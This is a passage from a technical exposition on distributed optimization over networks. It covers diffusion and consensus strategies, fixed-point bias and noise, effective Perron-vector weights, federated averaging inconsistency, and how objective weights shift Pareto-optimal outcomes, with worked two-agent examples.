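Chen and Sayed prove that the pattern in the table is general. Under suitable conditions, the distance between the fixed point and the Pareto-optimal solution is of order μ, where μ is the largest step-size. At the minimiser of the sum, the agents' gradients add up to zero but are generally not zero individually, so in every round the gradient steps push the agents in different directions by amounts proportional to μ. Averaging removes a fixed fraction of these differences, whatever the step-size, so they cannot build up beyond a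 multiple of μ.

A push that moved all the agents in the same direction would be much more harmful. Averaging does nothing against a common shift, and only the gradients resist it, with a force that is itself proportional to μ. A common push of order μ would therefore cause an error that did not shrink with μ. Chen and Sayed exclude this with the condition

θᵀ A_2ᵀ Ω Cᵀ = c_0 1ᵀ,

where Ω is the diagonal matrix of step-sizes, c_0 is a constant, 1 is the vector of ones and θ is a positive vector that the averaging steps determine. For either diffusion strategy without gradient exchange, θ satisfies Aθ = θ and measures each agent's long-run influence on the network's average. The condition then requires the product θ_k μ_k to be the same for every agent. It holds if all agents use the same step-size and A is doubly stochastic, which means that its rows as well as its columns add up to one.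 If the condition fails, the network settles near the minimiser of a differently weighted sum.

The theorem also requires the network to be connected, so that every agent's information eventually reaches every other agent.

Versini, Mangold and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD*, go beyond the order of the error and derive its leading term for adapt-then-combine with a symmetric A. If the costs have equal curvature, the agents' errors are approximately

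−μ (A + A² + A³ + ...) g,

where g lists the agents' gradients at the minimiser of the sum. Each power of A represents another round of averaging, and the series converges because the gradients add up to zero. In the example g is (4, −4) and each round keeps 80% of a difference, so the series multiplies g by 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 4. The predicted error is 0.16, against an exact value of 0.148.

The formula also shows that the error disappears if the agents share a minimiser, because g is then zero, or if every agent averages over the whole network with equal shares, because the first round of averaging then cancels the gradients. When curvatures differ, a further term shifts the average of the estimates too, so averaging the final estimates no longer recovers the exact compromise.

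### Noisy gradients

Agents that learn from data rarely know their exact gradients. For example, an agent that observes a stream of asset returns uses the latest return in place of the unknown mean. Chen and Sayed model the difference between the approximate and exact gradients as gradient noise. They assume that the noise has zero mean given the past, and that its variance is at most a multiple of the expected squared length of the gradient plus a constant σ_v². The noise can therefore be larger far from the minimiser and need not vanish at it.

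With noise, the estimates keep fluctuating around the fixed point. Each round adds variance of order μ² and removes a fraction of order μ of the existing variance, so the variance settles at order μ. Chen and Sayed's bound on the mean-square distance from the fixed point is accordingly of order μ. The squared distance from the fixed point to the Pareto-optimal solution is only of order μ², so they conclude that when the step-sizes are small, noise causes most of the error and the fixed-point error is negligible.

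How small the step-sizes must be depends on the problem. In the example, suppose that each agent's gradient carries independent noise with variance 1:

| Step-size μ | Squared fixed-point error | Variance from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0219 | 0.0013 |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.00013 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000026 | 0.0000125 |

At μ = 0.01, the fixed-point error contributes 16 times as much as the noise. The noise contributes more only when μ is below about 0.0005. Sparser networks and stronger conflicts between agents lower that threshold.

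Cooperation also reduces the effect of noise. Versini and colleagues show that, to first order in μ, the variance of each agent's estimate is inversely proportional to the number of agents, N. In the example it is roughly μ/(4N). The network's shape affects only the higher-order terms, but these can still matter in practice. When they fitted logistic regression models with a step-size of 0.001, adding agents reduced both variance and bias, but in a ring, where each agent has only two neighbours, the improvement eventually stopped.

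Noise can also move the point around which the estimates fluctuate, though not for quadratic costs such as those in the example. For other strongly convex costs, Versini and colleagues find an additional shift of order μ.

### Three phases of learning

*On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* describes how the agents approach the compromise over time by comparing the network with a reference algorithm in which a single computer runs gradient descent on the weighted sum with exact gradients. The network's error passes through three phases.

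In the first phase, if the agents start from different estimates, these move closer together and approach the path of the reference algorithm. The speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value, which measures the fraction of disagreement that remains after each round of averaging in the long run. In a well-connected network, this eigenvalue is typically close to 0, so the phase is short. Agents that start from the same estimate skip this phase.

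In the second phase, the agents move together towards the compromise at nearly the speed of the reference algorithm. That speed depends on the step-size and the curvature of the weighted sum. The network's connections affect the speed only through the weights in that sum.

In the steady-state phase, the mean-square error stays near a level proportional to the step-size. The reference algorithm's error would keep shrinking to zero because its gradients contain no noise, so a central computer that uses noisy gradients is a fairer comparison. The two researchers find that in any connected network, some choice of shares lets the agents match that computer's accuracy.

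The example shows the phases with exact gradients. Let agent 1 start at 0 and agent 2 at 12, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and μ = 0.01:

| Rounds | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 5.93 | 5.27 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.68 | 2.53 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 1.86 | 2.16 | 2.01 | 0.30 |

The second eigenvalue of A is 0.8, so most of the initial gap disappears within 20 rounds. The average approaches 2 much more slowly, closing only 2% of the remaining distance per round. A step-size of 0.001 would reduce the final gap to about 0.03, but the average would take about ten times as many rounds to approach 2. Most of the initial gap would still disappear in about 20 rounds.

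### The portfolio experiment

Chen and Sayed tested the algorithms on a simulation of the portfolio problem. They placed the ten agents at random and connected those close to each other. Each asset's return had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, independent of the others, and the budget was 5. Barrier functions penalised decisions that broke the budget, the tax rules or the ban on negative investments. All agents had equal weights.

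The agents that observed returns and fluctuations did not know these statistics and had to learn from samples. The agents averaged their estimates using the Metropolis rule. Two neighbours weight each other's estimates by one divided by the larger of their neighbourhood sizes, and each agent gives the remaining weight to its own estimate. These weights are symmetric, so the weight matrix A is doubly stochastic, and the condition on θ holds when all agents use the same step-size.

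Chen and Sayed compared the two diffusion strategies with consensus and with a central computer that used all the noisy gradients. Adapt-then-combine had the lowest mean-square error of the three distributed algorithms, followed by combine-then-adapt and then consensus. At μ = 0.1, the error of adapt-then-combine was about 8 decibels lower than that of consensus, or about one-sixth as large. All three approached the accuracy of the central computer as the step-size shrank, so the choice of algorithm mattered most for networks that need large step-sizes to adapt quickly.

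They also ran the algorithms with exact gradients to isolate the fixed-point error. The squared error fell a hundredfold for every tenfold cut in the step-size, as the theory predicts. Adapt-then-combine had a squared error up to 5 decibels lower than consensus, a factor of about three. Combine-then-adapt also did better than consensus, but in the two-agent example it was slightly farther from the compromise, so the ranking of these two depends on the problem.

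The experiment tests the conflict between return and risk better than it tests the tax and budget rules. Without the barrier functions, the costs of the three agents that observe returns and the four that observe fluctuations add up to −3(w_1 + ... + w_5) + 4(w_1² + ... + w_5²), which is smallest when the investment in each asset is 0.375. The total investment is then 1.875, far below the budget of 5, and it satisfies both tax rules with room to spare.

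### Removing the fixed-point error

With exact gradients, the agents can cancel most of the fixed-point error by running adapt-then-combine twice, once with step-size μ and once with μ/2. Versini and colleagues use Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, a method from numerical analysis, in which each agent doubles its second result and subtracts the first. The error is almost proportional to μ, so this leaves only a remainder of order μ². In the example with μ = 0.01, agent 1's two results are 1.852 and 1.923, and the combination is 1.994. In an experiment with 12 agents in four loosely connected clusters, extrapolation cut the error from about 0.01 to about 0.0001.

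Exact diffusion and gradient tracking remove the error completely when gradients are exact and the step-size is small enough. Exact diffusion adds a correction between the two steps of adapt-then-combine. *Private Decentralized Optimization with Noise Reduction and Bias Correction* (2026), which uses the method in a privacy-preserving algorithm, writes the correction in this form:

φ_k(i) = ψ_k(i) + w_k(i−1) − ψ_k(i−1)

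Each agent then averages the values φ instead of ψ. Once the agents have settled, ψ no longer changes, so φ_k equals w_k and averaging must leave the estimates unchanged. In a connected network, this is possible only if all the estimates are equal. If each agent starts with ψ_k equal to w_k, the average of the estimates follows ordinary gradient descent, so the shared estimate must be the minimiser of the sum. In the example, agent 1's gradient step at w = 2 gives 1.96, and the correction restores 2 before the agents average.

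In gradient tracking, each agent also keeps a running estimate g_k of the network's average gradient and uses it in place of its own gradient:

w_k(i) = Σ_l a_lk (w_l(i−1) − μ g_l(i−1))

g_k(i) = Σ_l a_lk g_l(i−1) + ∇J_k(w_k(i)) − ∇J_k(w_k(i−1))

Each agent k starts with g_k equal to its own gradient. Averaging spreads the gradient information, and the last two terms add whatever has changed in agent k's own gradient. If A is doubly stochastic, the average of the g_k always equals the average of the true gradients. At w = 2 the two gradients in the example are 4 and −4, so both g_k can settle at 0 and the agents stay at w = 2. The drawback is that each agent has to store and update an additional variable and share it with its neighbours.

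Gradient tracking can also amplify noise. *On the Spectral Dependence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Tracking* (Alghunaim, Cai and Sayed, 2026) studies how the effect of noise depends on the eigenvalues of the combination matrix A. The conflict between the agents' costs contributes a lasting error in plain decentralised gradient descent, but with gradient tracking the error from this conflict decays exponentially. However, if A has an eigenvalue close to −1, noise creates much more disagreement among the agents with gradient tracking than with the plain algorithm.

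An eigenvalue close to −1 arises when two agents almost swap their estimates in every round. If each agent in the example gives its own estimate a share of 0.1 and the other's a share of 0.9, the second eigenvalue is −0.8. According to the formulas in the paper, for small step-sizes the disagreement due to noise is then 50 times as large with gradient tracking as with adapt-then-combine. With the original shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.8 and gradient tracking produces about 40% less disagreement than adapt-then-combine.

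Alghunaim and colleagues prove that the penalty comes from the algorithm and not just from the earlier proofs. For two agents with identical quadratic costs, they calculate the exact long-run disagreement. If the second eigenvalue is −1 + Δ, with Δ small, and the step-size is small compared with Δ, the disagreement grows in proportion to 1/Δ³. They also mention a remedy for symmetric combination matrices. Each agent averages as before and then takes the midpoint between the result and its own value, which makes all the eigenvalues non-negative. In the example, this changes the shares from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.55 and 0.45, and the second eigenvalue from −0.8 to 0.1.

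## Which weights the network ends up using

When θ_k μ_k, the product of an agent's influence and its step-size, differs between agents, the network settles near the minimiser of an unequally weighted sum of their objectives. That minimiser is still Pareto optimal, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. The weights follow from the agents' influence and step-sizes, which engineers often set for speed or convenience.

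### Influence times step-size

Chen and Sayed, in *On the Benefits of Diffusion Cooperation for Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2013), derive the effective weights. If μ_max is the largest step-size in the network, the weight of agent k is

p_k = θ_k μ_k / μ_max.

For small enough step-sizes, all the agents settle near the one decision w at which

p_1 ∇J_1(w) + ... + p_N ∇J_N(w) = 0,

which is the minimiser of p_1 J_1(w) + ... + p_N J_N(w). Dividing by μ_max changes nothing here, because only the ratios between the weights matter.

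We can see why by averaging the agents' estimates with weights θ_k. When the agents combine their estimates, agent k's new estimate includes agent l's with share a_lk and has weight θ_k in the average. The total coefficient of agent l's estimate is therefore a_l1 θ_1 + ... + a_lN θ_N, which equals θ_l because Aθ = θ. Combining does not change the weighted average, so only the gradient steps move it. Each round they move it by minus the sum of θ_k μ_k ∇J_k(w_k), so it can come to rest only where that sum is zero. If the step-sizes are small, the estimates are close together, and the gradients are nearly the same as if all were evaluated at a single decision.

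The equation Aθ = θ also means that an agent's influence is the sum of the influence of every agent that uses its estimate, including itself, each multiplied by the share that agent gives it. An agent therefore has more influence when others rely on it, particularly when those others are influential too.

Suppose that in the running example agent 1 gives a share of 0.9 to its own estimate and 0.1 to agent 2's, while agent 2 gives 0.3 to agent 1's estimate and 0.7 to its own. The columns of A are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). The first row of Aθ = θ is θ_1 = 0.9θ_1 + 0.3θ_2, so θ_1 = 3θ_2 and θ = (0.75, 0.25). With equal step-sizes the network minimises 0.75w² + 0.25(w − 4)², which is smallest at w = 1. The costs there are (1, 9), compared with (4, 4) at the equally weighted compromise.

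Cutting agent 1's step-size to a third of agent 2's makes the products equal and restores w = 2. Tripling agent 2's step-size does the same. The table shows where adapt-then-combine agents settle with exact gradients, and roughly how much of the remaining distance their average covers per round:

| μ_1 | μ_2 | p_1 : p_2 | Minimiser | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Covered per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
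| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 : 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 2% |
| 0.0033 | 0.01 | 1 : 1 | 2 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 : 1 | 2 | 1.89 | 2.11 | 3% |

The first correction halves the speed, and the second leaves the agents further apart.

*On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* contains the general proof, which covers consensus and both diffusion strategies. The proof requires a connected network in which at least one agent gives its own estimate a positive share. Some agents may have a step-size of zero, in which case they pass on what they receive but their own costs have no weight.

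The sum of the objectives must be strongly convex under the effective weights, so these weights can determine whether the network converges. For example, let J_1(w) = w² and J_2(w) = −w²/2. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the sum is 0.625w², which has a minimum. With the weights reversed, the sum is −0.125w², which has no minimum, and the estimates diverge.

### Averaging rules and the weights they imply

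If A is doubly stochastic, every θ_k equals 1/N, so equal step-sizes give equal weights. Most earlier studies assumed such a matrix, which is why, according to *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks*, the difference between the intended and the effective sum did not appear in them.

A natural averaging rule does not have this property. Suppose all links run both ways and each agent gives equal shares to everyone in its neighbourhood, including itself. Each agent's influence is then proportional to the size of its neighbourhood. If one hub is linked to four other agents, the hub's neighbourhood has five members and each of the others has two. The hub's weight is 5/13, or about 0.38, and every other agent's is about 0.15. If the hub's cost is w² and every other agent's is (w − 4)², equal weights would give w = 3.2, but the network settles near 2.46.

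Equal weights are harder to arrange when some links run in only one direction. An agent controls the shares it gives to others but not the shares they give to it, so it cannot make its own row of A add up to one. *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks* (2025) points out that an agent can easily make its own shares add up to one, since it only has to count its incoming links. (Papers that use the term "row-stochastic" write an agent's shares in a row instead of a column.) However, the resulting Perron vector is unequal. *Decentralized Optimization over Time-Varying Row-Stochastic Digraphs* (2025) shows that even without gradient steps, repeated averaging with such shares leads to a weighted average of the starting values instead of the plain average.

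### Choosing the weights in advance

The formula also works in reverse. A designer who wants particular weights can look for a matrix A with the matching Perron vector, and the second part of *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* states that one always exists if the network is strongly connected. Chen and Sayed use the Hastings rule to build it. Let n_k be the number of agents in agent k's neighbourhood, including agent k. The share that agent k gives to a neighbour l is

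a_lk = (1/θ_k) / max(n_k/θ_k, n_l/θ_l),

and agent k keeps the rest for its own estimate.

For target weights (0.75, 0.25) and equal step-sizes, n_1 = n_2 = 2, so the maximum is the larger of 8/3 and 8. Agent 1 gives agent 2's estimate a share of (4/3)/8 = 1/6 and keeps 5/6. Agent 2 gives agent 1's estimate a share of 4/8 = 1/2 and keeps 1/2. The columns of A are therefore (5/6, 1/6) and (1/2, 1/2), and the product Aθ is

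(5/6)(0.75) + (1/2)(0.25) = 0.625 + 0.125 = 0.75,

(1/6)(0.75) + (1/2)(0.25) = 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25,

as required.

The rule works because θ_k a_lk equals 1/max(n_k/θ_k, n_l/θ_l), which stays the same if we swap k and l, so θ_k a_lk = θ_l a_kl. Summing over k gives θ_l, because agent l's shares sum to one, and therefore Aθ = θ. Agent k gives each neighbour at most 1/n_k, so the share it keeps for itself is never negative. Each agent needs only its own target and neighbourhood size and those of its neighbours. If all the targets are equal, the rule reduces to the Metropolis rule from the portfolio experiment. If the step-sizes differ, the designer sets θ_k in proportion to the desired weight divided by μ_k.

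Matrices with the same Perron vector can perform differently. The earlier matrix, with columns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), has the same θ as the Hastings matrix. At a step-size of 0.01, its agents settle at 0.97 and 1.09. The Hastings agents settle closer together, at 0.99 and 1.03, because they average more thoroughly.

A designer can also keep a doubly stochastic A and multiply each cost by its weight in advance, as Chen and Sayed did in their earlier work. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (2025) compares the two strategies and argues for building the weights into the matrix. The advantage is not universal. In the two-agent example, the Metropolis rule gives shares of 1/2, so both agents hold the same estimate after every round. With costs multiplied by 0.75 and 0.25, they settle at exactly 1.

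### Weights chosen to reduce noise

Chen and Sayed give accuracy as a reason to want unequal weights, regardless of whose cost matters more. When all the agents have the same minimiser, any positive weights lead to it, so the weights can be chosen to reduce error. If the costs also have equal curvature, the agents have equal step-sizes and their gradient noise is independent, the best weight for each agent is inversely proportional to the variance of its noise. A doubly stochastic matrix does worse unless all agents are equally noisy.

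They recommend the same rule for agents with different minimisers who want the Pareto-optimal decision with the smallest error. This is much harder to justify, because the weights now determine the decision. Suppose agent 2's gradient noise in the running example has variance 4 and agent 1's has variance 1. The rule gives agent 1 a weight of 0.8 and agent 2 a weight of 0.2. At a step-size of 0.01, it lowers the variance of the estimates from about 0.0031 to 0.0020, but it also moves the target from 2 to 0.8. Agent 2 gets a worse decision because its data are poor, and the gain in accuracy is tiny compared with the shift. A hospital with few or unreliable records would be in the same position.

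### Unequal local work in federated averaging

Federated averaging replaces the network with a server. In each round the server sends out the current model, every agent takes several gradient steps on its own cost, and the server averages the results. This reduces communication because agents exchange models with the server only once per round. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, show that this procedure minimises the wrong weighted sum if some agents take more steps than others. If agent k has intended weight π_k and takes τ_k steps per round, its effective weight is proportional to π_k τ_k. They call this mismatch objective inconsistency.

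Unequal numbers of steps act much like unequal step-sizes, since an agent that takes three steps moves about three times as far as an agent that takes one. In the running example, if agent 1 takes three steps per round and agent 2 takes one, with equal intended weights, the effective weights are 3/4 and 1/4. For small step-sizes, the model then settles near w = 1 instead of w = 2. At a step-size of 0.01, it settles at w = 1.015.

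Agents usually take unequal numbers of steps. Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) explain in *FedShuffle* that, in practice, each agent makes one or more full passes over its data each round, and that the number of training examples can vary by many orders of magnitude. An agent with three times the data then takes three times the steps. If the intended weights are also proportional to the amount of data, that amount is counted twice. Two hospitals with 3,000 and 1,000 records would have intended weights of 0.75 and 0.25 but effective weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

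Wang and colleagues also bound the resulting error, measured by the squared gradient of the intended sum. Part of the bound vanishes as training continues, but another part, 2χ²κ², remains. Here χ² is the sum of (π_k − p_k)²/p_k over all agents, with both sets of weights scaled to add up to one, and κ² measures how much the agents' gradients differ. In the example, χ² is 1/3 and κ² is 12 for the effective weights, so χ²κ² is 4, which equals the squared gradient of the intended sum at w = 1. A smaller step-size cannot remove the remaining part, which is zero only if the effective weights match the intended ones or the agents' gradients agree.

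FedProx is only a partial remedy. It adds a penalty to each agent's objective for moving away from the server's model. A strong penalty makes the earlier steps of each round count for less, which brings the weights closer to the intended ones but slows progress. With a moderate penalty, where each step halves the contribution of the steps before it, two agents that take three steps and one step get weights of 0.64 and 0.36.

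Wang and colleagues propose FedNova, in which the server divides each agent's total change by its number of steps before averaging. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided very unevenly among 16 agents. The agents took between 16 and 408 steps per round. After 100 rounds, FedNova raised test accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3% with plain gradient steps, and from 65.3% to 73.3% with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. When the agents also corrected their gradients towards the average of all agents' gradients, accuracy was 74.7% with or without FedNova.

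Horvath and colleagues instead divide each agent's step-size by the size of its dataset, which is the same repair as cutting agent 1's step-size to a third. They also describe a second source of bias, which arises when only some agents take part in a round and common software divides their weights by the total for that round's participants. If three agents have weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and two chosen at random take part in each round, the first agent's average weight is 0.44, not 0.5, because its large weight raises the total whenever it takes part.

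Unreliable connections have a similar effect. In *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling*, Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) derive that, if the intended weights are equal, an agent that takes τ_k steps and whose messages fail with probability q_k has an effective weight proportional to (1 − q_k)τ_k. If both agents in the example take one step, but agent 1 loses 10% of its messages and agent 2 loses 70%, the weights are again 3/4 and 1/4. FedNova's step counting cannot correct for lost messages. Since the effective weight is also proportional to how often the server selects an agent, Weng and colleagues adjust those frequencies to cancel both distortions, and report accuracy gains of 4.3% to 36% over other methods.

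Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, treat unequal work as one case of a wider problem, in which local operations no longer add up to the intended global one. Another case is when agents use adaptive methods, which rescale each gradient by its own history. If agent 2's method divides its gradients by three and agent 1's leaves them alone, the weights are again 3 to 1, even with equal numbers of steps. Corrections still need testing, because in some experiments in their survey a smaller discrepancy went with lower accuracy.

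The intended weights are also open to dispute. Sun and Tao note that weights proportional to the amount of data give each example equal influence, while equal weights give each agent equal influence. For the hospitals, the choice is whether each patient or each hospital should have equal influence.

### Networks where influence runs one way

The theorem on effective weights fails when some agents send estimates but never take in any from others. *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks* (Ying and Sayed, 2014) studies internally connected groups of senders and the groups of receivers that receive their estimates. Its examples include stubborn people in a social network, celebrities with thousands of followers who follow only a few accounts, and attackers who feed false data to their neighbours. A broken link can also create this structure.

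In the limit of small step-sizes, each sending group settles on its own Pareto-optimal decision, and the receivers' costs do not affect where any agent settles. Suppose agent 1 in the running example ignores agent 2, while agent 2 gives agent 1's estimate a share of 0.3. Then θ = (1, 0), and both agents approach agent 1's own minimiser, w = 0, as the step-size shrinks. At a step-size of 0.01, agent 2 settles at 0.18. If agent 2 reduces the share to 0.01, it settles at 2.66 at the same step-size, but at 0.08 when the step-size is 0.0001. A small share therefore keeps agent 2 away from agent 1's minimiser only if the step-size is large enough relative to the share.

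With several sending groups, the receivers can also end up in permanent disagreement. Suppose sender S has settled at 0 and sender T at 4. Receiver 1 gives shares of 0.2 to S, 0.2 to receiver 2 and 0.6 to itself. Receiver 2 gives 0.2 to T, 0.2 to receiver 1 and 0.6 to itself. In the limit each receiver's estimate must equal its own weighted average of the estimates it uses:

r_1 = 0.2 × 0 + 0.6r_1 + 0.2r_2

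r_2 = 0.2 × 4 + 0.2r_1 + 0.6r_2

The solution is r_1 = 4/3 and r_2 = 8/3. These equations contain no gradients, so the receivers would settle at these two points even if both had their minimiser at w = 100.

Ying and Sayed give the general solution as the matrix W = T_SR (I − T_RR)⁻¹, where T_SR holds the shares that receivers give to senders, T_RR holds the shares they give to one another, and I is the identity matrix. Each column of W lists the weights that one receiver's final estimate puts on the senders, and these weights add up to one. In the example, the first column is (2/3, 1/3) and the second is (1/3, 2/3).

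One-way links can also be useful when an agent's data are full of errors, because an agent that only receives can't pass those errors to the senders. But the same arrangement prevents an agent with good data and different interests from influencing the senders.

### Agreeing on priorities while optimising

The agents may disagree about the weights. Blondin and Hale (2020), in *A Decentralized Multi-Objective Optimization Algorithm*, let each agent start with its own priorities, one for each agent's cost, adding up to one. They mention self-driving cars that prioritise fuel and travel time differently. In every round, each agent first moves its priorities towards those of its neighbours. It then averages its estimate with theirs, weighting neighbour l's estimate by the priority it gives agent l's cost. It adds the priorities of unlinked agents to the weight on its own estimate. Finally, it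 takes a gradient step, with step sizes that shrink over time.

The agents' priorities converge to the plain average of their starting priorities. In one simulation, three agents gave the first cost priorities of 0.35, 0.22 and 0.63, and they agreed on 0.40. After 100,000 rounds, their shared decision was almost exactly the one that minimises the sum of the costs weighted by the agreed priorities.

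The theorem on effective weights helps explain why the estimates approach that minimiser. Let q_k be the agreed priority of agent k's cost. Once the agents agree, agent k gives neighbour l's estimate the weight a_lk = q_l, and l gives k's estimate the weight a_kl = q_k, so q_k a_lk = q_l a_kl. This is the symmetry behind the Hastings rule, and it makes the list of agreed priorities the Perron vector of the final matrix.

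Agreeing on common priorities by averaging gives a different result from using the initial priorities as fixed shares. If agent 1's priorities are (0.9, 0.1) and agent 2's are (0.3, 0.7), fixed shares give weights of (0.75, 0.25) and w = 1, while averaging gives (0.6, 0.4) and w = 1.6. Agent 1 gets more weight under fixed shares because its low priority for agent 2 is applied in every round, whereas averaging counts each agent's priorities once.

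An agent can still manipulate the average. If agent 1 claims priorities of (0.99, 0.01), the weights become (0.645, 0.355) and w falls to 1.42. However, Blondin and Hale show that the guaranteed speed of convergence falls as the smallest initial priority shrinks. For three agents, their bound on disagreement halves about every 97 rounds if that priority is 0.12, but only about every 14,000 rounds if it is 0.01. This is a weak deterrent to extreme claims, because these are worst-case figures and the slowdown affects every agent.

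### A coordinator with its own objectives

Sometimes one party sets a weight openly. Morales and Biccari (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Optimization Framework for Decentralized Learning with Coordination Constraints*, add a central coordinator, such as a regulator, with objectives of its own. The agents and the coordinator minimise

(1 − λ) × (average of the agents' costs) + λ × (average of the coordinator's objectives),

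where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 1/2 the coordinator weighs as much as all the agents together.

In practice, each agent adds the coordinator's objectives, multiplied by a factor that depends on λ, to its own cost. Unequal step counts or shares therefore shift weight among the agents but do not change the coordinator's part of the total. Varying λ reaches only some of the Pareto-optimal decisions because the agents' weights stay equal to one another. If the coordinator in the running example had the cost (w − 2)², the result would be w = 2 for every λ, although every decision from 0 to 4 is Pareto optimal.

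Morales and Biccari tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, with five agents training a neural network. The coordinator's objective was to keep the network's parameters small. When every agent had a random sample of all ten digits, accuracy fell from 98.4% at λ = 0 to 94.1% at λ = 0.87, and training failed at 0.88 or above. When each agent had only two of the digits, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.6% over the same range. They attribute this rise to a strong coordinator keeping agents from fitting their own two digits too closely.

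The second trend is uneven, with 77.7% at λ = 0.5 and 72.1% at 0.65, and with only one figure for each setting, it is unclear how much of this is chance. The values of λ are also not comparable between the two experiments, because the coordinator multiplied the squared length of the parameters by 100 in the first and by 10 million in the second. The same λ therefore gives a penalty 100,000 times as strong in the second experiment.

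## How the choice of weights moves the outcome along the tradeoff curve

The weights determine where on the tradeoff curve the agents end up, whether a designer chose the weights or they resulted from the agents' influence and step-sizes. For smooth convex costs, we can calculate both the point that a set of weights leads to and how far that point moves when the weights change.

### Weights as exchange rates

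In the two-agent plot, the supporting line at the chosen point is π_1 z_1 + π_2 z_2 = c, where c is the smallest possible weighted sum, and its slope is −π_1/π_2. If the tradeoff curve is smooth there, the line must be its tangent, since otherwise it would cross the curve. The slope of the curve at the chosen point is therefore

dJ_2/dJ_1 = −π_1/π_2.

In the running example, when the weights sum to one, the weighted sum equals (w − 4π_2)² + 16π_1π_2. It is smallest at w = 4π_2, where the costs are 16π_2² and 16π_1².

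| π_1 | π_2 | Decision w | J_1 | J_2 | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 12.96 | −9 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 | 1 | −1/3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 12.96 | 0.16 | −1/9 |

The ratio of two agents' weights determines how much one agent's cost must fall to offset a rise in the other's. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a change that raises agent 1's cost by one unit lowers the weighted sum only if it lowers agent 2's cost by more than three units. With more agents, a one-unit rise in agent i's cost is offset by a fall of π_i/π_j in agent j's cost, as long as the other costs stay fixed.

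An agent's weight is different from its share of the benefit. Each agent's cost ranges from 0 at its own minimiser to 16 at the other's. With equal weights, each agent gets 75% of its possible cost reduction. An agent with a weight of 0.25 still gets 44%, and one with a weight of 0.1 gets 19%.

The same weights also give a different outcome if the costs have a different shape. If the agents' costs were w⁴ and (w − 4)⁴, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give w = 1.64 instead of 1, and agent 2's cost would be about 4.3 times agent 1's instead of 9 times. Frommann (*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, 2026) warns that engineers often expect weights to express their preferences, although a weight's effect depends strongly on the scale of the costs and the geometry of the curve.

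### How far the decision moves

At the minimiser, the weighted gradients add up to zero:

π_1 ∇J_1(w) + ... + π_N ∇J_N(w) = 0.

If the weights change slightly, w has to move so that the equation still holds. Let H be the weighted sum of the second-derivative matrices of the costs, which measures the curvature of the whole sum. A small change dπ_k in each weight changes the left-hand side by ∇J_1(w) dπ_1 + ... + ∇J_N(w) dπ_N, and a small move dw changes it by H dw. These two changes must cancel, so

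dw = −H⁻¹ (∇J_1(w) dπ_1 + ... + ∇J_N(w) dπ_N).

For two agents whose weights add up to one, dπ_2 = −dπ_1 and the formula becomes

dw/dπ_1 = −H⁻¹ (∇J_1(w) − ∇J_2(w)).

In the example, H = 2π_1 + 2π_2 = 2 and the difference of the gradients is 2w − 2(w − 4) = 8. The derivative of w with respect to π_1 is therefore −8/2 = −4, which matches w = 4(1 − π_1). If the network's effective weights are 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.5 each, w shifts by only 0.04.

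The derivation requires H to be invertible, which strong convexity guarantees. The calculation above follows from the implicit function theorem, which *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems* (2019) and *Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) use to show that the minimiser varies smoothly with the weights.

Low curvature makes the decision much more sensitive to the weights. Suppose the costs are √(1 + w²) and √(1 + (w − 4)²), which are smooth approximations of the distances |w| and |w − 4|. Equal weights still give w = 2. The difference of the gradients there is 1.79, but H is only 0.089, so the derivative is −20. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 now shift the decision by about 0.2, five times as far as before.

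### Raising an agent's weight never raises its cost

At a smooth minimiser with two agents, the sensitivity formula gives

dJ_1/dπ_1 = −(1/π_2) ∇J_1(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇J_1(w),

which is never positive because H is positive definite. In the example at w = 2, agent 1's cost falls at a rate of 16 per unit of weight.

The result is much more general. It holds for any number of agents and any costs, convex or not, provided that the weighted sum has a global minimiser before and after the change. Let R(w) be the weighted sum of all the other agents' costs, and raise agent k's weight from a to b while the other weights stay fixed. If u is a minimiser before the change and v a minimiser after it, then

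R(u) + aJ_k(u) ≤ R(v) + aJ_k(v),

R(v) + bJ_k(v) ≤ R(u) + bJ_k(u).

Adding the two inequalities cancels R and leaves (b − a)J_k(v) ≤ (b − a)J_k(u). Since b is larger than a, J_k(v) ≤ J_k(u). Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024), in *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, prove the same lemma by contradiction, for a sum of two terms on an arbitrary set.

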